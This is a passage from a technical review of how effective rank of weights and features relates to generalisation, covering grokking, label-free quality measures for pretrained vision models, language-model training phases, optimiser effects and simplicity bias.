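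Weight decay may explain much of the delay between generalisation and the steepest fall in rank. When a direction stops receiving gradients, decay by a factor of 0.999 per step shrinks it to 37% of its size in 1,000 steps. If the network stops using its memorised answers as it generalises, the weights that stored them will shrink over about the same number of steps.

### Measuring before the fall is over

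How much further the rank falls after test accuracy rises depends on the network. In an audit of grokking measurements, Truong trained MLPs and transformers on addition modulo 59 and tracked the effective rank of the embedding matrix, which turns each number into a list of features. When test accuracy reached 90%, the rank was three to five times its final value in the MLPs and 1.3 to 1.5 times in the best-tested transformers.

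An early measurement can also hide differences between networks. Truong fixed the total norm of the MLP's weights at a different value in each group of runs. Two neighbouring groups had ranks of 46 and 48 at the 90% mark, but one ended at 42 and the other at 12. A researcher who measured only at the 90% mark would conclude that the two solutions were about equally complex.

Truong disputes that low rank coincides with grokking, because after generalising, the median MLP took another 17,000 to 18,000 steps to complete 90% of the remaining fall in rank, about as long as it had taken to generalise. Truong disagrees with Yunis and colleagues less than it seems, because Truong dates the end of the fall and they describe its beginning. Mehendale and Chopra's transformer is close to the one that Yunis and colleagues used, and its rank started falling before the 95% mark and fell most steeply soon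 after. These events would look simultaneous on a plot of the whole of training.

Layer normalisation, which rescales each feature vector to a standard mean and variance, increases the lag. Truong compared two transformers that differed only in whether they used it. By the time the network generalised, embedding rank had completed 87% of its total fall since initialisation without layer normalisation, and 25% with it. The comparison used few runs, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The 87% also includes the fading of the initial weights, so it is not evidence that a meaningful compression came first. The cause of the larger lag is unknown. Truong suspected that layer normalisation made the network's predictions independent of the scale of the embeddings, but only rescaling each embedding did not increase the lag, as 90% of the fall was over by the same point.

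Long training does not fully remove the problem. In some of Truong's MLPs, the rank levelled off at about 22 after they generalised, then fell to about 4 much later as the norm of their weights doubled. Stopping training on the plateau would have given a final rank of about 22.

### Generalising without a fall in rank

Some networks generalise before their effective rank falls. Mehendale and Chopra trained MLPs with one hidden layer of 128 units, which reached 95% test accuracy around step 12,600. The effective rank of the first layer was then about 116, slightly higher than at initialisation. The MLPs reached 100% accuracy by step 15,000, but the rank did not drop to 99% of its peak until around step 19,000.

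The later fall in effective rank in these MLPs was a side effect of the optimiser. The gradients had become so small that a constant in the optimiser's formula, meant only to prevent division by zero, effectively set the step size. A few strong directions kept growing, which lowered the effective rank. Weight decay usually lowers the rank, but here it limited the fall by restraining that growth. The rank fell by 15% without weight decay and by 0.5% with strong weight decay, yet the networks generalised at almost the same time.

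Similarly, in Truong's audit, the MLPs that ended with a rank of 42 had barely compressed, but they reached about 99% test accuracy.

A theoretical result also suggests that grokking does not require features to change. Amir (2026) proves in *On Grokking and the Dynamics of Generalization* that models with fixed features can still show an arbitrarily long delay followed by an arbitrarily sudden jump in accuracy.

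A model with two weights shows how this can happen. Suppose it predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, starts with both weights at zero, and should learn w₁ = −0.5 and w₂ = 1. In the training inputs, x₁ is 1 or −1 and x₂ is 0.01 or −0.01, with independent signs. In the test inputs, both are 1 or both are −1, and an answer is correct if the output has the right sign. Gradient flow quickly learns w₁. The mean squared training error is then only 0.0001, but every test output has the wrong sign. The gradient for w₂ is 10,000 times weaker because x₂ is small. If w₁ learns at a rate of 1 per unit of time, w₂ passes 0.5 after about 6,900 units, and at that moment every test answer becomes correct.

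The features x₁ and x₂ are fixed, so their rank cannot have caused the jump. A delay followed by a sudden improvement is therefore not in itself evidence of a change in rank. Transformers may grok differently, since their features do change.

### Why counting directions by accuracy misleads

One can also measure how many directions a network uses by truncating a weight matrix and finding the smallest number of leading singular directions that preserves 99% of the test accuracy. In Mehendale and Chopra's MLPs, this count fell from 110 around the time of generalisation to 65 at step 20,000, which looks like a large compression.

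But accuracy depends only on which answer scores highest. Over the same period, the typical margin between the correct answer and its closest rival grew from about 0.1 to 0.47. A truncation that cuts the margin by 0.2 changes the answer when the margin is 0.1 but not when it is 0.47, even if the network depends on the removed directions just as much in both cases.

Mehendale and Chopra therefore also counted the directions needed to keep the outputs themselves within 10% of their original values. The MLP needed 122 of its 128 directions both before generalisation and at step 20,000, so the apparent compression came from the growing margins. By the end of training, the count based on accuracy had risen again, to 89, while the effective rank had fallen to 104.

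The compression was real in the transformer. The count based on outputs was between 27 and 53 directions per matrix 3,000 steps before the 95% mark, and between 9 and 14 after it. Three of the four matrices had completed half of this fall by 740 to 960 steps before the mark, as the network was losing its memorised answers. The transformers in Xu's *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank* needed far more directions, but they had learned three tasks at once, and Xu truncated all the shared matrices together instead of one at a time.

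### Capping the rank

If low weight rank caused generalisation, imposing it from the start should make networks grok sooner. Mehendale and Chopra tested this by replacing a weight matrix W with a product AB, where A has r columns and B has r rows, so the rank of W cannot exceed r.

This change does more than limit rank. Gradient descent updates a product of two matrices differently from a single matrix, and weight decay on the two factors penalises the nuclear norm of their product. A fair comparison therefore needs a control with the same two factors but an r large enough not to limit rank.

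With a single matrix, the MLP reached 95% test accuracy after about 12,500 steps. With two factors, it needed only 1,670 steps with no limit on rank and 4,130 with a cap of 32. The cap therefore seems to make grokking three times as fast when the baseline is the single matrix, but the capped model needs two and a half times as many steps as the uncapped two-factor model, which is the proper control. With a cap of 16 or less, the MLP did not grok at all in 100,000 steps.

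The transformer is a better test because its final solution needs few directions, about 13 in the first feedforward matrix and 8 in the embedding. Mehendale and Chopra trained five networks at each cap for 25,000 steps. The table shows how many grokked and the average step at which those networks reached 95%.

| Largest rank allowed | Feedforward matrix capped | Average step | Embedding capped | Average step |
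|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit (control) | 5 of 5 | 14,100 | 5 of 5 | 18,050 |
| 32 | 5 of 5 | 14,350 | 1 of 5 | 15,750 |
| 24 | 4 of 5 | 16,312 | 4 of 5 | 16,312 |
| 16 | 3 of 5 | 16,417 | 0 of 5 | – |
| 8 | 1 of 5 | 12,500 | 0 of 5 | – |

No cap clearly helped, and capping the embedding kept 15 of 20 runs from grokking within the 25,000-step limit. Some of those 15 might have grokked later, since even the control took 18,050 steps on average. Some capped networks had lower averages, but these are not evidence of a speed-up because they leave out the runs that did not grok in time. With five runs per cap, the results are noisy, which probably explains why a cap of 24 on the embedding did better than a cap of 32.

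Penalising the nuclear norm gave a similar result in the MLP. It lowered the effective rank of the first layer from 116 to 79 shortly before the usual time of generalisation, and delayed generalisation from step 12,700 to step 16,200. This seems to conflict with the results DeMoss and colleagues got with an entropy penalty. However, the nuclear norm falls when all the weights shrink, while spectral entropy depends only on the relative sizes of the singular values. The delay could therefore come from smaller weights.

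Mehendale and Chopra conclude that compression is a signature of grokking, not its cause. The rank caps are strong evidence against the simple claim that lower weight rank speeds up generalisation, but weaker evidence about what happens during the transition. A network may need many directions to find a solution that uses only eight, and a cap imposed from the first step removes those directions during the search. Removing them halfway through the rise in test accuracy might have a different effect.

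### Features or weights?

Truong and colleagues report that rank falls before generalisation, while Mehendale and Chopra report that most of the fall comes after. One explanation is that features reorganise first and weight spectra change later, which is possible because features can be low-rank when the weights are not. This would also fit Brown and colleagues' finding that the manifold dimension of the last layer drops as transformers begin to generalise. But the studies differ in what they count as the fall, as well as in what they measure.

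| Source | Quantity | Event | Time of the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truong and colleagues | Entropy of transformer features | First drop of more than 0.05 in 1,000 steps | 1,020 steps before 99% accuracy |
| Mehendale and Chopra | Effective rank of transformer weights | Start of the second fall | 1,900 steps before 95% accuracy |
| Mehendale and Chopra | Directions of the same weights that the outputs need | Half of the fall complete | 860 steps before 95% accuracy |
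| Mehendale and Chopra | Effective rank of the same weights | Steepest point of the second fall | 900 steps after 95% accuracy |
| Truong | Effective rank of MLP embedding weights | 90% of the remaining fall complete | 17,000 to 18,000 steps after 90% accuracy |

Three of the rows describe the same matrix in the same set of transformers, but their dates differ by up to 2,800 steps. The choice of event and formula can therefore change whether rank appears to fall before or after generalisation, even if rank is always measured on weights and never on features. That may be enough to explain the disagreement.

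Measuring features and weights in the same runs would settle the timing, and Truong and colleagues propose to do so. Researchers should compute the effective rank of the features and of every weight matrix with the same formula, at least every 100 steps. For each, they would find the step at which half of the fall is complete and compare it with the step at which test accuracy is halfway up. If the features consistently reach their halfway point well before the weights do, it matters which of the two is measured. If both reach it together, the disagreement comes from the definitions of effective rank.

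A researcher could test causation by saving a network after it has memorised the training pairs but before it generalises, then training three copies further. One copy would have a penalty that holds its feature entropy at the current level, and another a penalty that keeps the effective rank of its weights from falling. The third would be a control, with a penalty that disturbs training equally but lets both measures fall. The mixing experiment lacked such a control. If only the first copy fails to generalise, falling feature entropy is necessary in that network. Pushing entropy down would be less informative, because features can concentrate in the wrong directions, as they did in the MLP whose entropy fell to 0.15.

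## Effective rank and the quality of pretrained vision and language models

Grokking experiments train small networks on a single task, whereas developers of large vision and language models train a network once on broad data and reuse its features for many tasks. Researchers often treat a high effective rank as a sign that these features are good, because some kinds of training can fail by making the rank too low. This seems to conflict with the idea that low rank helps networks generalise.

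### Dimensional collapse

Self-supervised learning trains a network on data without labels. A common method for images gives the network two altered versions of a picture, such as two different crops, and trains it to produce similar embeddings for both. The network could match them perfectly by giving every picture the same embedding, which would be useless. Contrastive methods such as SimCLR prevent this by pushing the embeddings of different pictures apart, while VICReg adds a penalty based on the embeddings' covariance matrix. Dimensional collapse can still occur, where the features occupy so few directions that useful information is lost.

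Garrido and colleagues give two reasons why collapse should hurt performance. The first is that a linear readout with a bias can raise the rank of its input by at most 1. Suppose a task has 1,000 equally common classes, and the readout should output 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The matrix of targets then has 1,000 equal singular values. If the features have rank 99, the readout's output has rank at most 100, which leaves at least 90% of the targets' sum of squares unexplained.

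This limit applies to regression error. A classifier only needs the correct class to have the highest score, and two features are enough if the classes are evenly spaced around a circle. With 1,000 classes, however, the correct score would exceed the next highest by only about 0.002%, so very little noise would cause mistakes.

The other reason is a theorem that Thomas Cover published in 1965. If N points in general position in R dimensions receive random labels from two classes, a flat boundary through the origin is more likely to separate them when R is larger or N is smaller. The probability is one half when N = 2R, so 100 features can separate about 200 randomly labelled points and 2,000 features about 4,000. The theorem is relevant to pretrained features because their developers do not know which tasks people will use them for. But it concerns exact rank and fit to training labels. Stretching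 the features with an invertible matrix can change their effective rank without changing which labels a flat boundary can separate. The theorem is a reason to distrust collapsed features, but it does not imply that raising the effective rank further will improve accuracy on new data.

### RankMe's original results

Garrido and colleagues trained 110 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with five self-supervised methods, varying settings such as loss weights, learning rate and weight decay. They computed RankMe from the projector's output on 25,600 images, then measured how well a linear classifier performed on the main network's features. Within each method, networks with a higher RankMe generally did better on ImageNet and other datasets. However, on a dataset of car models, the best VICReg network did not have the highest rank, and some networks with full rank were degenerate. Garrido and colleagues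 therefore called high rank "only a necessary condition".

They also used RankMe to choose training settings without labels, picking the run with the highest RankMe. The table compares this with choosing by ImageNet validation accuracy and with α-ReQ, an earlier label-free method that fits a power law i^(−α) to the covariance eigenvalues. The figures are ImageNet accuracies of a linear classifier on the projector's output, for five of the nine settings they tuned.

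| Setting | Chosen with labels | Chosen by RankMe | Chosen by α-ReQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| VICReg, learning rate | 59.7% | 59.7% | 36.2% |
| SimCLR, temperature | 56.9% | 56.5% | 51.5% |
| SimCLR, learning rate | 56.9% | 56.0% | 56.4% |
| DINO, teacher temperature | 54.6% | 53.3% | 53.3% |
| DINO, student temperature | 64.8% | 64.8% | 53.3% |

Over all nine settings, using RankMe instead of labels lowered performance by an average of 0.3 points, while using α-ReQ lowered it by 5.7. RankMe's result was good for a measure that needs no labels and no training, but the test was favourable because Garrido and colleagues deliberately varied settings that directly affect rank. Maximising rank is not safe in general, since adding independent noise to every feature also raises it. When Garrido and colleagues used a projector with 8,192 outputs, they had to ignore implausibly high ranks, because the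 main network has only 2,048 features.

### A comparison of 260 vision models

In 2026, Arputharaj and colleagues tested label-free measures on a far more varied collection of 260 pretrained vision models. Of these, 209 were trained with labels, 32 with self-supervision and 19 with both. The main results cover six datasets: CIFAR-100 and ImageNet (general objects), Food-101, Flowers-102, Places-365 (scenes) and EuroSAT (satellite images). ImageNet is the least informative because most of the models had already been trained on it.

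Arputharaj and colleagues froze each model and tested its features with two probes. The linear probe was a classifier fitted by regularised least squares. The nearest-neighbour probe gave each test image the label of the most similar training image. They then computed Spearman correlations, which compare the models' order by each measure with their order by accuracy.

Many of the 260 models are closely related, so their results are not all independent evidence. To estimate the uncertainty, Arputharaj and colleagues grouped models with the same base architecture, number of features and training objective, then resampled whole groups 1,000 times. They also corrected for the large number of significance tests. Parentheses in the table mark correlations that were not significant.

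| Dataset | RankMe, linear | RankMe, neighbour | Stable rank, linear | Stable rank, neighbour | Manifold dimension, linear | Manifold dimension, neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.50 | −0.60 | −0.55 |
| ImageNet | 0.22 | 0.37 | (0.10) | 0.40 | −0.63 | −0.67 |
| Food-101 | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.58 | −0.37 | −0.37 |
| Flowers-102 | (0.09) | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.60 | −0.76 | −0.69 |
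| Places-365 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.54 | −0.18 | −0.21 |
| EuroSAT | 0.42 | 0.56 | −0.26 | (0.03) | −0.21 | −0.25 |

Arputharaj and colleagues found that more accurate models tended to have a higher effective rank and a lower manifold dimension (estimated with TwoNN). Neither relationship is strong enough to choose a model by. Manifold dimension predicted accuracy well on general objects and flowers but poorly on scenes and satellite images. The correlation between stable rank and accuracy changed sign on EuroSAT with the linear probe.

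The results also depend on the choice of probe. A third spectral measure, the condition number of the feature matrix, correlated with linear-probe accuracy on four datasets, but most of these correlations vanished with the nearest-neighbour probe. Arputharaj and colleagues concluded that the condition number had mainly predicted the behaviour of the least-squares solver.

### Architecture, training objective and width

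Separating the models into groups changes the results. The next table gives the range of linear-probe correlations across the six datasets, with the number of significant correlations in parentheses.

| Group | Models | RankMe | Stable rank | Manifold dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 52 | 0.36 to 0.82 (6) | −0.64 to 0.80 (3) | −0.95 to −0.05 (5) |
| RegNet | 63 | 0.70 to 0.94 (6) | −0.16 to 0.60 (5) | −0.64 to −0.25 (4) |
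| ResNet | 64 | 0.55 to 0.84 (6) | 0.21 to 0.62 (4) | −0.62 to 0.28 (2) |
| Vision transformer | 55 | 0.18 to 0.65 (5) | −0.05 to 0.61 (4) | −0.91 to −0.06 (5) |
| Supervised | 209 | 0.18 to 0.52 (5) | −0.28 to 0.36 (3) | −0.66 to −0.11 (3) |
| Self-supervised | 32 | −0.18 to 0.62 (2) | 0.37 to 0.89 (6) | −0.88 to 0.28 (5) |

Arputharaj and colleagues conclude that manifold dimension is the most reliable measure overall. The pooled results support this, but RankMe was more consistent within individual architectures, where it had significant correlations in 23 of 24 cases, compared with 16 for manifold dimension. RankMe would have been a much better measure for choosing among ResNets.

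Some of RankMe's success may be due to model size. Wider networks tend to be more accurate, and their features can also span more directions, which allows a higher RankMe. When Arputharaj and colleagues divided RankMe by the number of features, five of the six pooled correlations with linear-probe accuracy were no longer significant, and the sixth, for EuroSAT, became −0.55. Among RegNets on CIFAR-100, the correlation fell from 0.90 to −0.54.

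Dividing by width can overcorrect, so the negative values don't show that concentrated features are better. Suppose a network with 400 features has an effective rank of 100, and a more accurate one with 1,600 features has an effective rank of 200. Accuracy then rises with effective rank but falls with effective rank per feature. Neither comparison shows whether spreading the features out would help a network of fixed width. Comparing many models with the same number of features would be more informative.

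When Arputharaj and colleagues controlled directly for the number of parameters, the correlation for manifold dimension stayed significant on five datasets, including ImageNet (−0.67), but was close to zero on Places-365.

Among self-supervised models, stable rank predicted accuracy on every dataset, while RankMe did so on only two. This may not count against RankMe, which Garrido and colleagues designed for self-supervised networks, because they had compared runs of a single method and used the projector's output. The group is also small and not entirely self-supervised, since the training data listed for three of its 32 models include fine-tuning on ImageNet-1k.

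Arputharaj and colleagues also tested a measure called Self-Cluster, which is closely related to the participation ratio. It scales each feature vector to length one and compares the sum of squared cosines between all pairs with the sum for evenly spread vectors. For d features and many inputs, it is approximately (d/PR − 1)/(d − 1), where PR is the participation ratio of the uncentred, rescaled features. Self-Cluster correlated negatively with the accuracy of self-supervised models, from −0.63 to −0.91 on five datasets, so models with a higher participation ratio were generally more accurate. The correlation was not significant for supervised models. Some supervised vision transformers had values close to 1, meaning that almost all their feature vectors point the same way. A large shared mean would have this effect, so centring the features might change the result.

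### Spread-out classes, simple neighbourhoods

Good features can have a high effective rank and a low manifold dimension because effective rank is a global measure and manifold dimension is a local one. Suppose the features of 1,000 classes have equally distant centres, and the images in each class vary slightly along five directions. The centres spread equally over 999 directions, so the effective rank is close to 999. An image's nearest neighbours almost always belong to its own class, so TwoNN gives a dimension of about five.

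Both properties help a classifier. Widely spread centres leave large margins between classes, and having few local directions suggests that the network has discarded variation that doesn't affect the label. Dimensional collapse would move the centres closer together and lower the effective rank, but it could leave the manifold dimension at five. Noise in every direction would raise both the effective rank and the manifold dimension.

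The correlations for individual architectures are consistent with this account. For ConvNeXt models on CIFAR-100, accuracy has a correlation of 0.82 with RankMe and −0.81 with manifold dimension. These two values imply that the correlation between RankMe and manifold dimension is below about −0.32. Schulte and Rügamer found that TwoNN estimates rise and fall with spectral entropy across a network's layers, but across these 52 models the two must be negatively correlated.

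### What correlations across models leave open

A correlation across finished models can't show what would happen if a developer changed a model's rank, because the models also differ in size, data, length of training and objective, all of which can affect both rank and accuracy. Architecture alone has a large effect. On CIFAR-100, RankMe's correlation with accuracy is 0.24 when all architectures are pooled, but between 0.60 and 0.90 within every architecture.

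Public collections of models also suffer from selection bias. Developers rarely publish models that failed, so these collections contain few with severe dimensional collapse. Collapse could therefore be very harmful even if effective rank correlates only weakly with quality in such a collection. Garrido and colleagues included runs with poor settings, which may be one reason they found a clearer relationship.

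Following a single model through training avoids differences between models, but rank and accuracy can both rise during training without either affecting the other. Kapil and Upla trained a vision transformer with labels from 100 ImageNet classes and measured its token features on the same 1,000 validation images after each of 100 epochs. Effective rank rose in nearly every layer, and most in the final summary features. Supervised training therefore need not lower the rank of features, even in a network that starts with many directions available.

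### Rank during language-model pretraining

The effective rank of a language model's features can rise and fall during a single training run. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, studied checkpoints of models from two open families, Pythia and OLMo-2, ranging from 160 million to 12 billion parameters. They passed 15,000 text sequences through each checkpoint and took the last layer's features for the last token of each sequence. They call their measure RankMe but compute it from squared singular values, so their figures are not comparable with those of Garrido and colleagues.

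The loss fell almost steadily, but the effective rank went through three phases:

1. It collapsed while the learning rate was ramping up. Models at this stage produced repetitive text.
2. It then grew two- to threefold.
3. It fell again as variance concentrated in the strongest directions. In OLMo-2 7B, further rises and falls followed.

Li and colleagues compared these phases with what the Pythia models had learned. To measure memorisation of short phrases, they checked how closely a model's probabilities matched those of a predictor that looks up the longest matching passage in the training data. On their test questions, about 89% of those passages were at most five tokens long. The match improved as rank rose, peaked near the end of the rise and then levelled off. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, improved mostly while rank was falling, while accuracy on SciQ, a set of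 multiple-choice science questions, improved in both phases.

Across checkpoints, SciQ accuracy correlated negatively with effective rank in all six models tested, with coefficients from −0.62 to −0.89. This is the opposite of the usual result for vision models, but the sign depends on which checkpoints are included. Accuracy rose throughout, so the correlation is positive while rank is rising and negative while it is falling. If more of the checkpoints come from the period of falling rank, the overall correlation will be negative. The p-values imply about 20 checkpoints for each Pythia model. They are also calculated as if successive checkpoints were independent, which overstates the evidence.

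Li and colleagues tested the finished models more directly by removing the strongest directions of the features, or keeping only those, and measuring SciQ accuracy again. Guessing would give about 25%.

| Model | All directions | Without the top 10 | Without the top 50 | Only the top 10 | Only the top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 83.8% | 84.9% | 83.5% | 22.5% | 31.8% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 89.6% | 89.3% | 90.6% | 20.2% | 32.7% |
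| OLMo-2 7B | 97.0% | 96.6% | 97.0% | 15.5% | 30.8% |

The strongest directions were neither necessary nor sufficient for accuracy. Deleting them usually flattens the remaining spectrum and so raises its effective rank, but accuracy barely changed. Variance therefore poorly predicts which directions these models need for the task, as it did for the weight changes in the arithmetic transformers of *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank*. Li and colleagues take the result as support for measures that use the full spectrum, but it is also a reason to doubt that effective rank itself determines accuracy.

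A small linear model reproduces the rise and fall in effective rank. It learns features and a readout together by gradient descent on the classification loss, and each singular value grows at a rate proportional to its size, as in a two-layer linear network. The model learns common classes first, and spreading them apart raises the effective rank. It learns rare classes later. If there are fewer features than classes, it has to reuse existing directions for the rare ones, and the strongest direction grows fastest, which lowers the effective rank.

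The fall in rank disappeared when Li and colleagues made all classes equally common, gave the model nearly as many features as classes, or replaced the classification loss with squared error. Language models meet all three conditions for the fall, because some words are much more common than others, the vocabulary is far larger than the number of features, and training uses a classification loss. This plausibly explains the fall as a consequence of the loss and the word frequencies, but it doesn't show that the fall improves the model.

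### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Li and colleagues also followed Tülu 3.1, which the research institute AI2 built from Llama 3.1 8B in three stages. The effective rank of the features rose during supervised fine-tuning on example answers and again during direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. It then fell during reinforcement learning, which rewarded answers that a program could verify.

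The fall coincided with a loss of variety on a set of competition mathematics problems, as measured by pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. After 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning, the model did better than its starting point at k = 16 but worse at k = 256. For example, a predictable model that always solves the same 60% of the problems and never the rest scores 60% at any k, while a model that solves each problem in 5% of attempts scores 56% at k = 16 and almost 100% at k = 256.

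Li and colleagues suggest that a higher effective rank helps a model search for solutions, though they describe their findings as "primarily correlational". Their evidence comes from a single sequence of training stages, and reinforcement learning would concentrate the model on answers that already work regardless of how its rank changed.

### Rank within a prompt

Effective rank can also describe how the tokens of one text differ from each other. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) computed, at every layer, the spectral entropy of the Gram matrix of a prompt's token features. In Pythia, a decoder that predicts each token from those before it, this prompt entropy dipped sharply in the middle layers. The dip deepened during training and was more pronounced in larger models. In BERT, an encoder that sees the whole text at once, the entropy stayed high across all layers.

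Prompt entropy can move in the opposite direction from Li and colleagues' effective rank. If all tokens in a prompt had the same features, but those features differed greatly between prompts, the effective rank would be 1 within each prompt and high across prompts.

Skean and colleagues then used the features of each layer for 32 tasks such as classifying and clustering texts. The best middle layer beat the last layer by 2 to 16%. It would be natural to credit the dip in entropy, but the middle layers were also better in BERT, which has no such dip. Entropy was associated with task performance across the layers of a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, but less strongly than some of the other measures they tested. They used distance correlation, which has no sign, so the result does not say whether higher or lower entropy is better. (Their theorem that effective rank is at most the exponential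 of this entropy also fails under Roy and Vetterli's definition. In the running example, the values are 3.36 and 2.28.)

Fine-tuned models gave mixed results too. Skean and colleagues examined two versions of Llama 3 8B adapted to produce text embeddings. Both responded more consistently than the original to small changes in the text, but one had higher prompt entropy than the original and the other had lower.

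In *Predict and Reconstruct*, Boukhari (2026) trained two small text encoders with the same architecture on the same Wikipedia data. One learned only to fill in masked words, and the other, the hybrid, also learned to predict the features of hidden passages. The table gives the ranks of their sentence features and the scores of simple classifiers trained on the frozen encoders.

| Task | Effective rank, hybrid | Effective rank, masked words only | Score, hybrid | Score, masked words only |
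|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 384 | 364 | 67.6 | 68.7 |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 299 | 301 | 63.1 | 59.8 |
| MNLI (inference) | 406 | 391 | 50.8 | 51.4 |
| STS-B (similarity) | 390 | 372 | 0.281 | 0.283 |

On all four tasks, the encoder with the higher effective rank had the lower score. The differences are small, both encoders are weak, and each had only one run. The ranks were also computed from each feature's maximum over a sentence's tokens, whereas the classifiers used the average. Still, there is no sign in these results that the extra rank was useful.

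### Weight spectra under Muon and Adam

Changing the optimiser can also change rank, without changing the architecture or data. Adam and its variant AdamW rescale each weight's step separately. Muon instead replaces the update to a whole weight matrix with one whose singular values are all close to 1. For an update with the singular values of the running example, this raises the stable rank from 1.375 to about 4. Adding up such updates should also make the singular values of the weights more even.

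*Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) reports that the effective rank of the feedforward weights in a 160-million-parameter language model rose during training with Muon. In *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026), the attention weights of another language model had higher stable rank and spectral entropy under Muon than under Adam throughout pretraining. *How the Optimizer Shapes Learned Solutions in Equivariant Neural Networks* (2026) finds the same in most layers of three networks that classify three-dimensional shapes. In one of these networks, the features also had higher rank under Muon, with about twice the effective rank at the final layer.

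*Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) also proves that, for a simplified classifier, Muon gives a higher effective rank than Adam at every training loss below that of uniform guessing. Comparing the optimisers at equal loss matters because otherwise the difference could simply mean that one had made more progress.

Weights with flatter (more even) singular values do not always perform better. In *The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon* (2026), a small language model trained on Shakespeare kept a higher stable rank and reached a better validation loss with Muon than with AdamW. AdamW did better on CIFAR-10 with a vision transformer of matching architecture and training budget. The paper suggests that flat updates help when a task needs many directions and are unnecessary or harmful when it needs few. Updates can also be too flat for language models.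 In *HTMuon* (2026), models with 60 and 135 million parameters made worse predictions when trained with updates whose singular values were exactly equal than with Muon's usual, slightly uneven ones.

*Spectrally Targeted Muon* (2026) attributes most of Muon's effect on the weights to limiting the largest singular values and less to raising the small ones, so part of Muon's advantage may have little to do with weak directions. Under AdamW, weight matrices that started at zero were still gaining rank at the end of training, so a lower rank may partly reflect slower learning.

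These comparisons change the whole course of training along with the rank. *Spectral Weight Decay* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of rank by keeping the optimiser fixed and varying the strength of a weight decay designed to lower rank. With Muon, large reductions in the effective rank of the weights came with a steep rise in validation loss. The networks may have needed the directions that the decay suppressed, though strong decay could also have hindered training in other ways. The effect of a given coefficient also depends on the optimiser, as reaching a mean effective rank of about 300 took a coefficient of 0.4 with Muon and 0.8 with Adam.

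## When low-dimensional features generalise worse

A network needs only enough features to get its training labels right. If several features predict the label, a bias towards few directions can leave the network relying on only one of them. Accuracy on similar data does not reveal this, because that feature still predicts the label there. Accuracy falls on new data where the feature no longer does. Dimensional collapse is a different problem, since it discards information that familiar tasks need. The poor performance of Huh and colleagues' deep networks on high-rank targets is also a different problem, because the task needed nearly every direction.

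### Ignoring a perfect predictor

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built datasets with several predictive features of different difficulty. In one, MNIST-CIFAR, every image is a handwritten digit stacked on a CIFAR-10 photograph. One class pairs zeros with cars and the other pairs ones with trucks, so either half is enough to determine the label.

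Four standard image networks reached 100% accuracy on images that were half digit and half photograph. Shah and colleagues then shuffled one half at a time among the images. Shuffling the photographs did not change the predictions, but shuffling the digits reduced accuracy to chance. GoogLeNet, one of the four networks, classified the photographs with 95.4% accuracy when trained on them alone, so they were not too hard to learn.

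The bias can lower accuracy even when the training and test data come from the same distribution. In another dataset, a simple feature predicts the label 95% of the time, and several harder features, coordinates along which the two classes alternate in seven bands, predict it perfectly. Fully connected networks trained on all the features reached about 95% test accuracy and fell to chance when the simple feature was shuffled. They fitted 98% to nearly 100% of their training examples, so they must have memorised most of the examples that the simple feature got wrong. The same networks reached 100% test accuracy when trained without the simple feature.

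Relying on one feature also makes a network easier to attack. Suppose 50 features each predict the label, and reversing any one takes a change of the same length. An attacker must reverse at least 25 of them to defeat a majority vote, which takes a change √25 = 5 times as long as reversing one. Averaging several networks and training on attacked inputs did not solve the problem in these experiments, because the networks still ignored all the harder features.

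Shah and colleagues designed these datasets to have a large gap in difficulty, and they only conjecture that the same happens in natural data. They also define simplicity by the number of straight pieces in the decision boundary, which does not directly measure rank.

### A theorem that leads to rank one

Morwani and colleagues connect the two with a theorem about two classes whose input coordinates are independent given the label. In one coordinate, a threshold at zero separates the classes, and every example lies at least γ ≥ 1 away from it. No threshold works in any other coordinate, because positive examples can take the values −1 and +1 while negative examples can take the value 0. At least one of these other coordinates still determines the label completely.

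The network has one infinitely wide hidden layer of ReLU units and is initialised in the "rich" regime, where training changes the weights substantially. If gradient flow converges and some technical conditions hold, every hidden unit eventually depends only on the coordinate with the threshold. The first-layer weight matrix then has rank 1, however many other coordinates could have helped with prediction.

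This happens because gradient flow here maximises the smallest output margin for weights of a fixed size. In the other coordinates, positive examples lie on both sides of the negative ones, so a weight on one of those coordinates that raises a unit's response to some positive examples lowers it for others. A weight on the threshold coordinate can raise the response to all of them.

A network can have a large output margin even when inputs are close to its decision boundary. Suppose γ = 1 and there are 100 other coordinates, each equal to ±1 for positive examples and 0 for negative ones. The network's boundary is 1 away from every example. A classifier that used the other coordinates could place its boundary 5 away from every example, because each positive example is √100 = 10 away from the negative ones in those coordinates.

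### The swap test

Morwani and colleagues tested the prediction on four datasets:

- Imagenette, which has ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes
- a version of Imagenette with only two of the classes
- Waterbirds, where the background usually matches the type of bird
- MNIST-CIFAR.

They passed the images through a frozen ResNet-50 and trained a network with 100 hidden units on its 2,048 output features. The effective rank of the first-layer weights dropped sharply towards the end of training on all four datasets. Effective rank also fell in networks with two or three hidden layers, though less in the initial layers.

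A network with low-rank weights can still make predictions that depend on many directions, because weak directions can matter. To check for this, Morwani and colleagues took the subspace spanned by the strongest singular directions of the first layer. They then combined the features of two images, taking the component inside the subspace from image A and the rest from image B. If only the subspace matters, the network should predict the label of A.

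| Dataset | Dimensions of the subspace | Accuracy on unmixed features | Agreement with label of A | Agreement with label of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-class Imagenette | 1 | 93.1% | 89.9% | 49.5% |
| Imagenette | 10 | 79.5% | 75.9% | 9.3% |
| Waterbirds | 3 | 91.9% | 91.5% | 62.5% |
| MNIST-CIFAR | 1 | 99.7% | 94.2% | 55.2% |

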